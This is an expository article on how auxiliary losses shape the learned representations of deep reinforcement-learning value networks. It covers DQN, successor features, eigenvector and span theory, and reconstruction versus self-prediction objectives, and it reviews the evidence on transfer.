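# How auxiliary losses shape reinforcement-learning representations, and why their effect on transfer is poorly understood

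## What an auxiliary loss does inside a value network

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from rewards instead of labelled examples, often using a deep neural network that estimates future reward. Researchers often train the same network to predict something else as well, such as the image it has just received, the next image, or the reward on the next step. This added training objective is called an auxiliary loss, and it is meant to change what the network's inner layers compute. Auxiliary losses often speed up learning. Many researchers have also hoped that they produce inner layers that transfer to new tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) compared how eight auxiliary losses affect transfer in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, and wrote that the role of these losses "remains poorly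 understood".

### States, values and Q-learning

In the standard set-up, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents at textbook length, an agent (the program) interacts with an environment (a video game, say, or a simulated robot) in discrete steps. At step t the environment is in some state sₜ. The agent picks an action aₜ, and the environment returns a number, the reward rₜ₊₁, along with a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from states. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The usual measure is the discounted return, which shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

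Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and no other reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a move that reaches the exit immediately is worth 1, and the first of twenty moves on the shortest route is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. An agent that knew these values for the best policy could reach the exit by taking the highest-valued move in every cell.

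Q-learning is a method for finding them. It relies on the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action under the best policy equals the expected reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. In a small maze, the agent can keep a table of action values and adjust each entry towards that sum. A video game has too many screens for a table, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used a neural network instead in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, took raw pixels as input and output one value for each available action. With the same settings on seven Atari games, it beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

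Training works on single transitions. The agent was in s, took a, received r and landed in s′. The network's estimate for (s, a) should then move towards a target y, and the loss is the squared gap between the two:

y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), with the maximum over a′

L_value = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

Here θ is the network's current parameters and θ⁻ is an older copy of them. Because the target includes the network's own prediction at the next state, s′, this is called bootstrapping, or temporal-difference (TD) learning. Training treats y as a constant, even though nearly the same network produced it. This is called a stop-gradient. The loss can reduce the gap by changing the estimate at s, but not by moving the estimate at s′ towards it.

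Bootstrapped targets carry little information early in training. Until the agent in the maze first reaches the exit, every r is zero and every target is γ times one of the network's own arbitrary outputs. Later the targets become more informative, but they keep moving as the network changes, whereas the targets in supervised learning are fixed from the start, as Mnih and colleagues point out. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason to add other objectives, because the environment's dynamics and rewards supply richer signals than shifting value targets alone.

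### One trunk, two heads

A value network consists of a trunk and a value head. The trunk is the early layers, which turn the input into a vector of numbers φ(s), called the features or representation. The value head turns the features into action values. In the 2013 DQN, the trunk took four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, passed them through two convolutional layers and ended in a layer of 256 units. The value head was a single linear layer with between 4 and 18 outputs, depending on the game.

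An auxiliary loss needs a second head on the same trunk. This auxiliary head takes φ(s) and outputs a prediction of something else, and L_aux measures how wrong that prediction is. The network then trains on the joint loss

L = L_value + λ·L_aux

where λ is a weight that the experimenter chooses. Write θ from here on for the trunk's parameters alone, w for the value head's and u for the auxiliary head's. The value loss does not depend on u, and the auxiliary loss does not depend on w, so the gradients split:

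∂L/∂w = ∂L_value/∂w

∂L/∂u = λ·∂L_aux/∂u

∂L/∂θ = ∂L_value/∂θ + λ·∂L_aux/∂θ

Each head receives only the gradient of its own loss, while the trunk receives the sum of both gradients through the features it outputs. Suppose the trunk outputs three features for some state, and the value loss has gradient (0.4, 0, 0) with respect to them, so that only the first feature currently affects the value error. If the weighted auxiliary gradient is (−0.3, 0.5, 0), the sum is (0.1, 0.5, 0). The second feature, which the value loss alone would have left unchanged, now changes substantially. The first barely changes because the two losses push it in opposite directions. Both effects are common, which is why the same auxiliary loss can help one agent and hinder another.

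The weight λ therefore matters. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, trained agents in the first-person game VizDoom with an auxiliary task of predicting the input image. The agents scored lower when the weight was too small or too large, and the best value differed between game scenarios.

The auxiliary head has no use after training, because the agent chooses its actions from the value head and nothing downstream uses the auxiliary output. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal define an auxiliary task as one whose sole purpose is to help the representation by supplying extra gradients. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) add that the extra head increases the number of parameters during training but doesn't change the set of value functions the agent can express, which matters for any fair comparison.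 Removing the head leaves a trunk whose weights differ from those it would have had without the auxiliary loss.

An agent's representation can hold most of what it has learned. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) took agents trained on Atari games, destroyed the parameters of their output heads and kept the rest. Retraining the agents was far faster than the original training.

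The stop-gradient is also an experimental tool. Blocking the value gradient before it enters the trunk removes the first term of the third equation above, so the auxiliary loss alone shapes the features. Zheng and colleagues did this with an actor-critic agent, which has a policy head beside its value head and trains both from reward. Their auxiliary targets were predictions of random functions of future observations, conditioned on random action sequences. The heads still learned from reward, but no gradient from reward reached the features. These agents outperformed ordinary ones trained entirely from reward. So an auxiliary gradient can be enough to build usable features, at least for the game the agent is playing.

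### What the auxiliary head predicts

Auxiliary losses use a few main kinds of target. In input reconstruction, the head reproduces the observation that the trunk received. In next-state prediction, it combines the features with the chosen action to predict the next observation or that observation's features (latent self-prediction). In inverse dynamics, the head uses the features of two successive states to infer which action came between them. In reward prediction, it predicts only the next step's reward. Some heads learn a value function for a signal (a cumulant) other than the task's reward, by predicting the signal's discounted sum. Successor features are an example in which the cumulants are the network's own features. Contrastive losses pull together the features of related observations, such as two frames close in time, and usually push unrelated ones apart.

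Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form with any number of heads, each with its own weight λᵢ. They also distinguish auxiliary losses from auxiliary tasks, terms that Wang and colleagues, among others, use interchangeably. In the survey, an auxiliary loss is any loss that the agent optimises jointly with the main objective. An auxiliary task is a narrower term for an extra prediction that is made from the features and needs its own parameters. A loss that only pulls the features of similar states together, with no head, is therefore an auxiliary loss but not an auxiliary task. The dispute over transfer mostly concerns auxiliary tasks in this sense, which have a head that can be discarded.

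According to the survey, auxiliary tasks give the trunk something to learn from when reward is rare and act as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting. The survey also lists three drawbacks: there are no theoretical guarantees that these tasks help the main objective, it is hard to say what makes a good one, and the loss weights are laborious to tune.

### How the practice spread

Auxiliary losses are older than deep reinforcement learning. A tutorial by the research lab RBC Borealis traces them to a 1990 paper by Suddarth and Kergosien, who found that extra training targets, which they called "hints", removed local minima in a very small network. In 2011 Sutton and colleagues had an agent learn many value functions for signals other than reward, but each had separate weights, so learning one could not improve the features used by another.

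*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) made auxiliary losses popular. It added three objectives to the actor-critic agent A3C to form an agent named UNREAL. Pixel control divided the centre of the screen into a 20 by 20 grid and trained separate action values for each cell, with the amount of change in that cell's pixels as the reward. Reward prediction trained a small head to classify the next reward as positive, zero or negative from three recent frames. Because rewards were rare, the researchers sampled stored experience so that half the examples led to one. This skew could not directly bias the value estimates, because the reward head was used only to train the trunk. Value replay trained the ordinary value function further on stored experience.

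On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D environment, UNREAL raised the mean score from A3C's 54% of an expert human's score to 87%, and the median from 45% to 92%. It reached A3C's best score about ten times faster on average. Each added objective helped and made the agent less sensitive to its learning settings. On three maze levels, adding a plain reconstruction loss to A3C sped up early learning but lowered the final score. These results are strong evidence that UNREAL outperforms A3C, but weaker evidence that it learns better features. UNREAL reused stored experience and plain A3C did not, so part of the gain may come from extra training on the same data. The comparison also did not test the trunk on a new task.

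*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) described most deep reinforcement learning methods of the time as using auxiliary tasks. Reconstruction and contrastive losses then spread to agents that control simulated bodies from camera images, a line of work that the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) traces.

Agents today often have several auxiliary heads. The value network of Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, has two value heads and three auxiliary heads, which predict the next observation, the features up to five steps ahead, and the reward over the next few steps. Its joint loss has the same form as the one above, with weights of 0.1, 5.0 and 1.0. Averaged over 28 simulated control tasks, the agent beat the strongest earlier methods that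 relied on one kind of prediction. Adding the losses together was not enough to produce this gain. The researchers also had to put a small linear layer between the shared features and the self-prediction loss, which they suspect constrains the features too tightly when applied directly. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others.

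### Transfer, and what researchers disagree about

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the task on which the agent trained, not transfer. Transfer means learning a new task faster with features from an earlier one than from scratch. The strictest test freezes the features. The experimenter trains an agent on a first task, copies its trunk into a new agent, fixes the trunk's parameters θ, and trains only a new, randomly initialized value head on the second task. For comparison, another agent starts from random parameters and may adjust all of them. If the agent with the frozen trunk learns faster, the features transferred. Wang and colleagues prefer this test to fine-tuning, in which the trunk keeps learning, because a trunk that helps only when it can keep changing might not have learned a reusable representation.

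Even a clear success on that test doesn't establish the cause. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal note that an auxiliary gradient might help the network find sooner the features it would have found anyway, or lead it to different and possibly better ones. Similarly, Shelhamer and colleagues could not tell in 2016 whether pre-training on auxiliary losses helped because the trunk had captured something about the environment or merely because pre-training had left the weights easier to train.

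A third possibility is that the benefit comes from something else that changed along with the loss. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) gives a small, clean example in which the agent had to keep track of a hidden state. On one task where the base learner struggled, the agent received an extra input that occasionally revealed the state, and an auxiliary loss trained it to predict that input. Average reward reached 0.93 with both additions and 0.90 with the extra input alone, so the input accounted for most of the success.

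There are three views of how an auxiliary loss affects a value network. The first is that its gradient makes the features more general, because a trunk that serves many predictions cannot overfit to a single value function. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) warns against this overfitting. The second is that the loss mainly improves training, since a steady extra signal can, for instance, stop the features of different states from collapsing into one another. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) demonstrates this effect in a simple foraging task. The third, sceptical view is that much of the apparent benefit comes from network size, inputs or tuning, and shrinks when two agents differ only in the loss.

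## The case that auxiliary predictions make features more general

The view that auxiliary losses make features more general rests on what a linear value head can express. Suppose an environment has n states and the trunk outputs d features for each. Write the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, with n rows and d columns. A linear head with weights w then produces the values of all n states at once:

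V̂ = Φw

Each column of Φ is one feature, a list of n numbers, one per state. The head can only add multiples of these columns together. The vectors it can produce this way form the span of the columns, so it can fit a value function V exactly only if V lies in that span.

A single value function V can be represented by one feature column equal to V, with a weight of 1, and the other d − 1 columns can hold anything. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* calls this the "value-as-feature" solution and rejects it, on the grounds that a good representation should serve a broader goal such as control or transfer. Action values need one column per action, as *The Value-Improvement Path* points out. The first DQN had 256 features and at most 18 actions, so fitting the values of one policy takes up at most 18 of the 256 directions. The value loss does not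 constrain the rest, and features trained on it alone can specialise.

If auxiliary heads have to predict T value functions exactly, all T must lie in the span of the features. When T is larger than d, this is usually impossible, and the features that minimize squared error span the top d principal components of the value functions, the d directions that capture the most variation in them. The geometric study proves this for linear heads. A new value function will then also be easy to fit, as long as it resembles those used in training.

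The same study shows that this condition matters, because a large number of predictions did not guarantee general features. It trained networks with 16 features in Four Rooms, a small grid maze of four connected rooms with a goal in one of them. Features trained on one value function looked like that value function or its negative, and captured little beyond the distance to the goal. Features trained on the value functions of 1,000 random policies were even worse, because almost all random policies avoid the goal. Features trained on 1,000 value functions of purposeful policies, each of which seeks reward from some states and avoids it from others, picked out rooms and the paths between them. When the researchers then learned a policy on top of fixed features, the features from purposeful policies worked well, while the single-value features failed however many of them there were.

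Predicting a quantity can also help an agent more than receiving it as input. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2016 comparison by Mirowski and colleagues, in which an agent that had to predict a depth map did significantly better than one that received the map as input. Access to the depth information alone can't explain the gap, because the second agent already had it. Prediction may have reshaped the features, but a steadier training signal would also explain the result. In the hidden-state example in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, by contrast, the extra input accounted for most of the gain.

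### Successor features

There is one kind of prediction for which the link to new tasks is exact. Fix a policy, and let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under that policy. Let r be the vector of rewards that the agent collects in each state, counting from the current one. The Bellman equation for this policy is V = r + γPV. Moving the V terms to one side gives

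V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ is the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. The matrix doesn't include the reward, so an agent that knows it can compute the policy's values for any reward function with one multiplication.

The matrix has one row and one column per state, which rules it out for a video game. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with features. Suppose the expected reward for a transition is linear in d features of that transition, so that r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w for some weight vector w. Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features of successive transitions after the agent takes action a in s. Then

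Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γ·φ₂·w + γ²·φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γ·φ₂ + γ²·φ₃ + …]·w

= ψ(s, a)·w

The second line follows because w is the same at every step and can come out of the expectation. The vector ψ(s, a) contains the successor features, the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy. If every transition has its own feature, ψ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each transition and is essentially Dayan's representation.

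Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation with φ in place of reward, so any method that learns values can learn them, including TD learning. When the reward changes, ψ stays the same, and the agent only has to find the new w by ordinary regression on one-step rewards. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal for which food and water change in worth as it becomes hungry or thirsty, while its surroundings work as before, so only w changes.

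Successor features give exact values only for rewards that are linear in the chosen features. Any reward can meet this condition in principle, since the reward itself could be one of the features. For transfer, however, someone would need to include the new task's reward before knowing the task.

Successor-feature prediction is also one of the eight auxiliary losses that Wang and colleagues compared.

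### A worked example with three states

Take three states in a row. From state 1 the agent stays or moves to state 2, each with probability 0.5. From state 2 it moves to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. From state 3 it stays or moves back to state 2. The rows of P are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). With γ = 0.9, the successor representation is:

| Start | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | Visits to state 3 |
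|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4.36 | 3.10 | 2.54 |
| State 2 | 3.10 | 3.79 | 3.10 |
| State 3 | 2.54 | 3.10 | 4.36 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − 0.9), the discounted number of steps in an endless run. If state 3 gives a reward of 1, the values are the last column, (2.54, 3.10, 4.36). If state 1 also gives a reward of −0.5, the values are the last column minus half the first, (0.36, 1.55, 3.09).

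Now suppose the trunk has room for only two features. The eigenvectors of P are natural candidates. An eigenvector is a vector that P merely rescales, and the factor is its eigenvalue λ. Here the vector (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1, the vector (1, 0, −1) has eigenvalue 0.5, and the vector (1, −2, 1) has eigenvalue −0.5. The successor representation has the same eigenvectors and multiplies each by 1/(1 − γλ), which comes to 10, 1.82 and 0.69. It therefore amplifies the parts of a reward function that vary slowly across the row and damps the part that jumps from state to state. The reward (0, 0, 1) is a sum of all three:

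(0, 0, 1) = ⅓·(1, 1, 1) − ½·(1, 0, −1) + ⅙·(1, −2, 1)

Multiplying each part by its factor gives the values:

V = 3.33·(1, 1, 1) − 0.91·(1, 0, −1) + 0.11·(1, −2, 1)

Without the last term, which is small, the values are (2.42, 3.33, 4.24), each within 0.23 of the true value. If the reward moves to state 1, the true values become (4.36, 3.10, 2.54). The same two features then give (4.24, 3.33, 2.42), with errors of the same size, and the only change is the sign of one weight.

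By comparison, a trunk that trained on the first value function alone and kept it as its only feature must approximate the new task's values with a multiple of (2.54, 3.10, 4.36). The best multiple is (2.30, 2.81, 3.95), which is off by up to 2.06 and ranks the states in the wrong order, so an agent relying on it would move away from the reward.

The comparison is uneven because the specialised trunk has one feature and the eigenvectors provide two. Adding a constant feature to the trunk lowers its largest error to 0.44, which is not much worse than the eigenvectors' error. But the value loss never needed that feature, so the trunk would have it only by chance. The two eigenvectors also can't represent the values for every reward. If the reward is in state 2, the true values are (3.10, 3.79, 3.10), but the fit from the eigenvectors is 3.33 in every state, so the head can't rank the middle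 state above the others.

The example also depends on the head being linear. The old values 2.54, 3.10 and 4.36 are all different, so a head with hidden layers could map each one to any new value. Such a head only needs features that differ between states. The span argument is about how easily a simple head can learn a new task, which still matters when experience is scarce.

### When the policy changes

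Everything so far holds only for one policy. A new reward usually requires a new policy, which has a different P and different successor features. In the three-state row, the matrix and the values above are for an agent that moves at random.

Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing successor features for several policies, one for each task the agent has already solved. Given a new w, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the one with the highest value. They prove that the resulting policy is worse than any stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the stored values. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, that bound is 2. On navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm, the method clearly outperformed the alternatives.

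That guarantee applies to an agent that keeps its successor features and uses them to choose actions. When predicting them is only an auxiliary loss, just the trunk carries over to the next task. Researchers hope that features good enough to predict ψ are also good for learning the next task's values, but the theorem doesn't show this.

*The Value-Improvement Path* answers the fixed-policy objection differently, and for a single task. An agent learning one game passes through a long sequence of policies, each with its own value function, and its features have to serve the later ones too. If the features can fit every value function along this path to within ε, the gap between the final policy's values and the best possible ones is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800, so the bound is too loose to predict a score, but it does suggest that the features should cover the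 value functions along the path. The future ones are unknown, so the researchers trained auxiliary heads to predict the values of the agent's past policies.

They tested this with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. They saved each network every 2 million frames and measured how well a linear head on its features could fit the value functions from up to 15 checkpoints earlier and later. Features trained to predict the values of past policies fitted future value functions best, and the fitting error was a good though imperfect predictor of the final score. Agents trained with these predictions roughly doubled the mean and median score of plain Double DQN. Agents that predicted the values of random cumulants did worse overall but best in some games where reward is hard to find. This is good evidence that auxiliary predictions can widen the features in the way the span argument requires. However,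 the test covers only successive policies in one game with one reward, and a new task would be a much larger change.

### Whether training finds these features

Good features may exist without gradient descent ever arriving at them. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, treated learning as a differential equation and followed it over time. With a plain table of values and no features, TD learning changes the values at the rate

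dV/dt = r − (I − γP)V

The values converge to the correct ones, and the error along each eigenvector of P shrinks at its own rate, 1 − γλ. In the three-state row, the rates are 0.1, 0.55 and 1.45, so the jumpy error disappears first and the constant error last. Late in training, the remaining error therefore lies along the top eigenvectors, even if the reward is zero everywhere. Monte Carlo training, which uses the full observed return as its target instead of bootstrapping, shrinks all the errors at the same rate, so it does not concentrate the remaining error along the top eigenvectors.

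Lyle and Rowland then added features and many heads. In an ensemble, all the heads predict the same value function from different random starting weights. To make the mathematics tractable, they fixed the head weights at those starting values and let the number of heads go to infinity. Without reward, the features then follow

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

The span of the features approaches that of the top eigenvectors of P. In the three-state row, a trunk with two features would learn the constant and the left-right difference, the pair that served both tasks above. But the features also shrink toward zero. After 10 units of time, the constant part has fallen to 37% of its starting size and the left-right part to 0.4%. An agent faces this situation early in a game where reward is rare, and its features risk collapse. Adding reward doesn't keep the ensemble's features varied either. When the head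 weights are scaled so that the reward term doesn't vanish in the limit, every feature becomes a multiple of the one value function, which is the value-as-feature solution again.

Random cumulants, where each head predicts the value function of its own randomly drawn reward, avoid both problems. In the limit the features become (I − γP)⁻¹Z, where Z is a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, so each feature is the value function of a random reward and the features no longer vanish. The main directions of their distribution are the leading singular vectors of the successor representation, (I − γP)⁻¹. Lyle and Rowland show that these are the best possible features, on average, for an unknown reward drawn from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction. This is the closest any result comes to proving that auxiliary prediction makes features general.

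It needs strong assumptions. The policy is fixed, the heads are linear and infinitely many, and the features are tabular, so that training can set the features of each state independently. A real trunk shares its weights across states and can't do this. The theorem about eigenvectors also assumes that P has real eigenvalues, no two of the same size. (The three-state row breaks this last condition, with 0.5 and −0.5, but its decay rates still differ.)

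Fixing the head weights affected the features. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights learn in Four Rooms, with 10 features and 20 heads, a feature first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, then moved to the least smooth one, which has the most negative eigenvalue. They also found that heads for several policies or discount factors have the same effect in the limit as heads for the average policy or discount factor. In that limit, varying the predictions in these ways has no additional effect unless the weights of the different groups of heads start in separate directions.

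In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) assumed that the heads are always at their best setting for the current features, rather than fixed, and studied where the features stop changing. With Monte Carlo targets, the features come to span the top singular vectors of the matrix of true auxiliary values. With bootstrapped targets, if there is one cumulant per state and training visits all states equally, the features can stop changing only when they span an invariant subspace. The transition matrix P maps such a subspace into itself, so the expected next features are a linear function of the current ones. When the eigenvalues of P are real, every invariant subspace other than the one spanned by the top eigenvectors is unstable, meaning that a small disturbance pushes the features away from it. Le Lan and colleagues do not prove that training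 always reaches the top one.

The two answers are the same when P is symmetric, as it is in the three-state row. Most environments aren't symmetric, since an agent that heads for a goal rarely goes back the way it came. The extreme case is a cycle in which state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1. Two of the eigenvalues of P are then complex numbers, and no two-dimensional invariant subspace contains the constant vector, so a trunk with two features never settles. In the experiment, its span kept rotating for as long as training ran. Le Lan and colleagues prove that all the rotating versions are equally good, on average over random rewards, for learning the main value function by TD, because the head's weights rotate to compensate.

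The best features for a new task also depend on how the new head learns. If it learns from full returns, the top singular vectors of the successor representation are optimal on average over random rewards. If it learns by TD, as value heads usually do, neither these vectors nor the invariant subspace is optimal in general. In a four-state test, the invariant subspace had the lower error once the environment was far enough from symmetric. The theory therefore doesn't identify one set of features as the most general, even for a fixed policy. For latent self-prediction, Le Lan and colleagues cite a closely related eigenvector result by Tang and colleagues.

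Random cumulants also need to be numerous. For Monte Carlo training, Le Lan and colleagues bound the distance between the learned span and the ideal one. Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes at least 100 more cumulants than features.

### Tests on Atari, Four Rooms and Mountain Car

Lyle and Rowland's analysis suggests that random cumulants should help most where reward is rare. They tested this with a Double DQN agent on five Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, known for its scarce reward, and on a version of Pong that hid the negative rewards. The agent with random cumulants generally did well where reward was sparse, most of all in Montezuma's Revenge. They were surprised that it also beat the baseline in games with frequent reward, though its training was unstable in Seaquest.

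The evidence on sparse reward is limited to two games. The researchers built sparse versions of three more, but no agent learned to play any of them. They also tuned the random-cumulant agent's learning rate, gradient clipping and cumulant scale, but tried fewer settings for the ensemble agents. Each agent's scores come from the game it trained on, so we can't tell from the scores whether its features are more general or merely didn't collapse.

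Le Lan and colleagues came nearer to a transfer test. They collected experience from a uniformly random policy, 100,000 steps in Four Rooms and 200,000 in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. They then trained a network on auxiliary value predictions alone, without showing it the task's reward. The predictions numbered 40 in Four Rooms and 80 in Mountain Car. Next they replaced the auxiliary head with a fresh value head and trained the whole network on the real task as an ordinary DQN. They compared four kinds of cumulant:

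- the top singular vectors of the successor representation, computed from the environment's dynamics
- random numbers from a normal distribution
- learned indicator signals, each active in about 15% of states
- clusters of states, based on features from a contrastive loss

Averaged over 30 runs, pre-training sped up learning on the real task in both environments. The singular vectors and the clusters worked best, and both reflect how the environment moves from state to state. This supports the theoretical claim that good cumulants depend on the dynamics. The clusters are more practical because computing the singular vectors requires the dynamics, which an agent normally doesn't know.

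The experiment's design limits what it shows about transfer. The trunk kept learning on the real task, so the experiment tested fine-tuning rather than frozen features. The plain DQN also had neither the extra experience nor the 400,000 pre-training updates. The comparison among the four kinds of cumulant is fairer because they all had the same data and number of updates.

### Which policy the auxiliary prediction should follow

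An auxiliary value prediction needs a target policy as well as a cumulant, because the discounted sum it predicts depends on how the agent behaves. For pixel control, Jaderberg and colleagues trained a separate policy for each auxiliary task to maximise that task's cumulant. Lyle and Rowland's heads for random cumulants used the agent's main policy instead. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (Rafiee, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compared these choices of policy directly, with the features frozen.

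The experiments used four target policies: a random one, a "sticky" one that repeated its previous action with probability 0.9 and otherwise chose at random, a greedy one that learned to maximise the cumulant, and the policy of the main task. The environments were Mountain Car, Acrobot (where the agent swings up a two-link arm) and two small grid worlds seen as pixels, one of them with a locked door and a key. The cumulant was either the observation itself or its change from one step to the next. The agent made 12 predictions at once in Mountain Car, for two observed quantities at six discount factors, and 36 in the grid worlds, one for each cell of a grid laid over the image. After pre-training, a new network learned the main task on top of the frozen features, in 30 runs per condition.

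Almost every combination of policy and cumulant beat an agent without pre-training, and even the random policy usually helped. With the observation as cumulant, the sticky and greedy policies were best in Mountain Car, the random policy was best in the world with the locked door, and the choice of policy made little difference in the other two environments. With the change in observation as cumulant, the greedy policy was best in almost every environment. That combination closely resembles pixel control, which may partly explain why pixel control worked.

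Auxiliary predictions about the main task's policy tended to be among the less useful ones. When the cumulant was the change in observation, the agent did worse in Acrobot after pre-training on these predictions than with no pre-training, although they worked well in the grid worlds. This counts somewhat against the idea that auxiliary predictions should stay close to the main task. It fits the span argument better, since predictions about other behaviour require the features to cover more.

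Rafiee and colleagues don't explain the pattern, which may have a simpler cause. During pre-training the agent followed the target policy, so the choice of policy also determined which states the network saw. In the grid worlds, the greedy condition rotated through dozens of policies, one for each cell, and probably collected more varied experience than a single policy would. The features may have improved because of the data, the predictions, or both. The new network had two hidden layers of 100 units, so the results also don't show whether a linear head could have extracted the useful information, which is the case the theory covers.

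## Reconstructing the input or predicting the next state

A trunk that turns an image into a few dozen features has to leave out most of the image, and the auxiliary target helps determine what it keeps. Reconstructing the observation makes the features keep whatever helps redraw it, while predicting the network's own features at the next step makes them keep whatever helps with that prediction. Researchers disagree about which target is better for an agent. The answer seems to depend on whether the value loss also trains the features and on how much of the observation is relevant to the task.

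### The two losses

In input reconstruction, the auxiliary head is a decoder D, a network that turns the features of an observation s back into a full observation:

L_rec = ‖D(φ(s)) − s‖²

The bars and the square stand for the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the observation. The features act as a bottleneck. If the observation has 675 numbers and the trunk outputs 32, the trunk can't copy its input, and the loss is lowest when the 32 numbers capture the parts of the observation that vary most. Without a bottleneck, the loss can reach zero even if the trunk learns nothing. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues, 2023) left input reconstruction out of its comparison because its network passed on the raw observation together with the features, so a decoder could have copied the observation.

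Next-state prediction comes in two forms, and both use a predictor F that takes the features and the action a. One form keeps the decoder and predicts the next observation, s′:

L_next = ‖D(F(φ(s), a)) − s′‖²

Latent self-prediction drops the decoder and compares features with features:

L_self = ‖F(φ(s), a) − sg[φ(s′)]‖²

The trunk computes φ(s), and the predictor combines φ(s) with the action to predict the next features. The predictor needs the action because moving left and moving right in a maze lead to different cells. The trunk also processes s′ to produce the target, φ(s′). Because of the stop-gradient, written sg, the loss changes the predictor and the features of s but doesn't move the features of s′ towards the prediction. Many agents compute the target with a second copy of the trunk, whose parameters are a slow moving average of the first one's.

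An observation used as a target comes from the environment and stays the same throughout training, whereas the next features come from the network and change as it learns. TD learning also builds its targets from the network's own output, but each TD target includes a real reward from the environment, and the targets in L_self have no such term.

### Why constant features solve self-prediction, and what prevents them

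If the trunk outputs the same vector c for every observation and the predictor outputs c after every action, L_self is zero but the features contain no information. A decoder would have to reconstruct every observation from the same c, so its loss would be high unless all observations looked alike. Even so, agents that use latent self-prediction don't usually end up with constant features, and *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2023) explains why in a simplified setting.

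They fixed the policy, left out the action and used linear networks. As before, Φ is the matrix with one row of features per state and P is the policy's transition matrix, so PΦ contains the expected next features. The predictor becomes a square matrix F, and the prediction error is

R = ΦF − PΦ

The first condition is that the predictor learns much faster than the trunk, so that F is always the best one for the current features. By the rules of least squares, the remaining error is then uncorrelated with the features, so ΦᵀR = 0, where Φᵀ is Φ with its rows and columns swapped. The stop-gradient is the other condition. It leaves the loss only one way to change Φ, through the term ΦF, and the features follow

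dΦ/dt = −RFᵀ

Multiplying the right-hand side by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀRFᵀ, which is zero, so every change in the features is at right angles to the existing features. The matrix ΦᵀΦ, which is determined by the lengths of the feature columns and the angles between them, therefore stays constant. Columns that start out different can rotate together, but they can't merge or shrink to zero.

Without the stop-gradient, the loss also changes Φ through the target, which adds the term PᵀR. The same multiplication then gives

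d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = −2RᵀR

The diagonal of RᵀR consists of sums of squares, so each feature column shrinks for as long as the predictor makes errors on it.

Tang and colleagues simulated this in 100 random environments, starting with two perpendicular feature columns. The columns stayed almost perpendicular when both conditions held, but began to line up when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to predictors that take the action as input, trunks that summarise part of the history, and targets from a slowly updated copy of the trunk.

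Deep networks show the same effect, though less neatly. Ni and colleagues trained trunks with 50 features on simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, and estimated the features' rank, the number of independent directions they spanned, over 512 states. The rank started at 50. When gradients flowed through the target, the rank collapsed and returns fell on every task. With a stop-gradient, the rank held up better. On the MiniGrid grid-world tasks, however, a plain stop-gradient also lost rank and only the slowly updated copy preserved it, although the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

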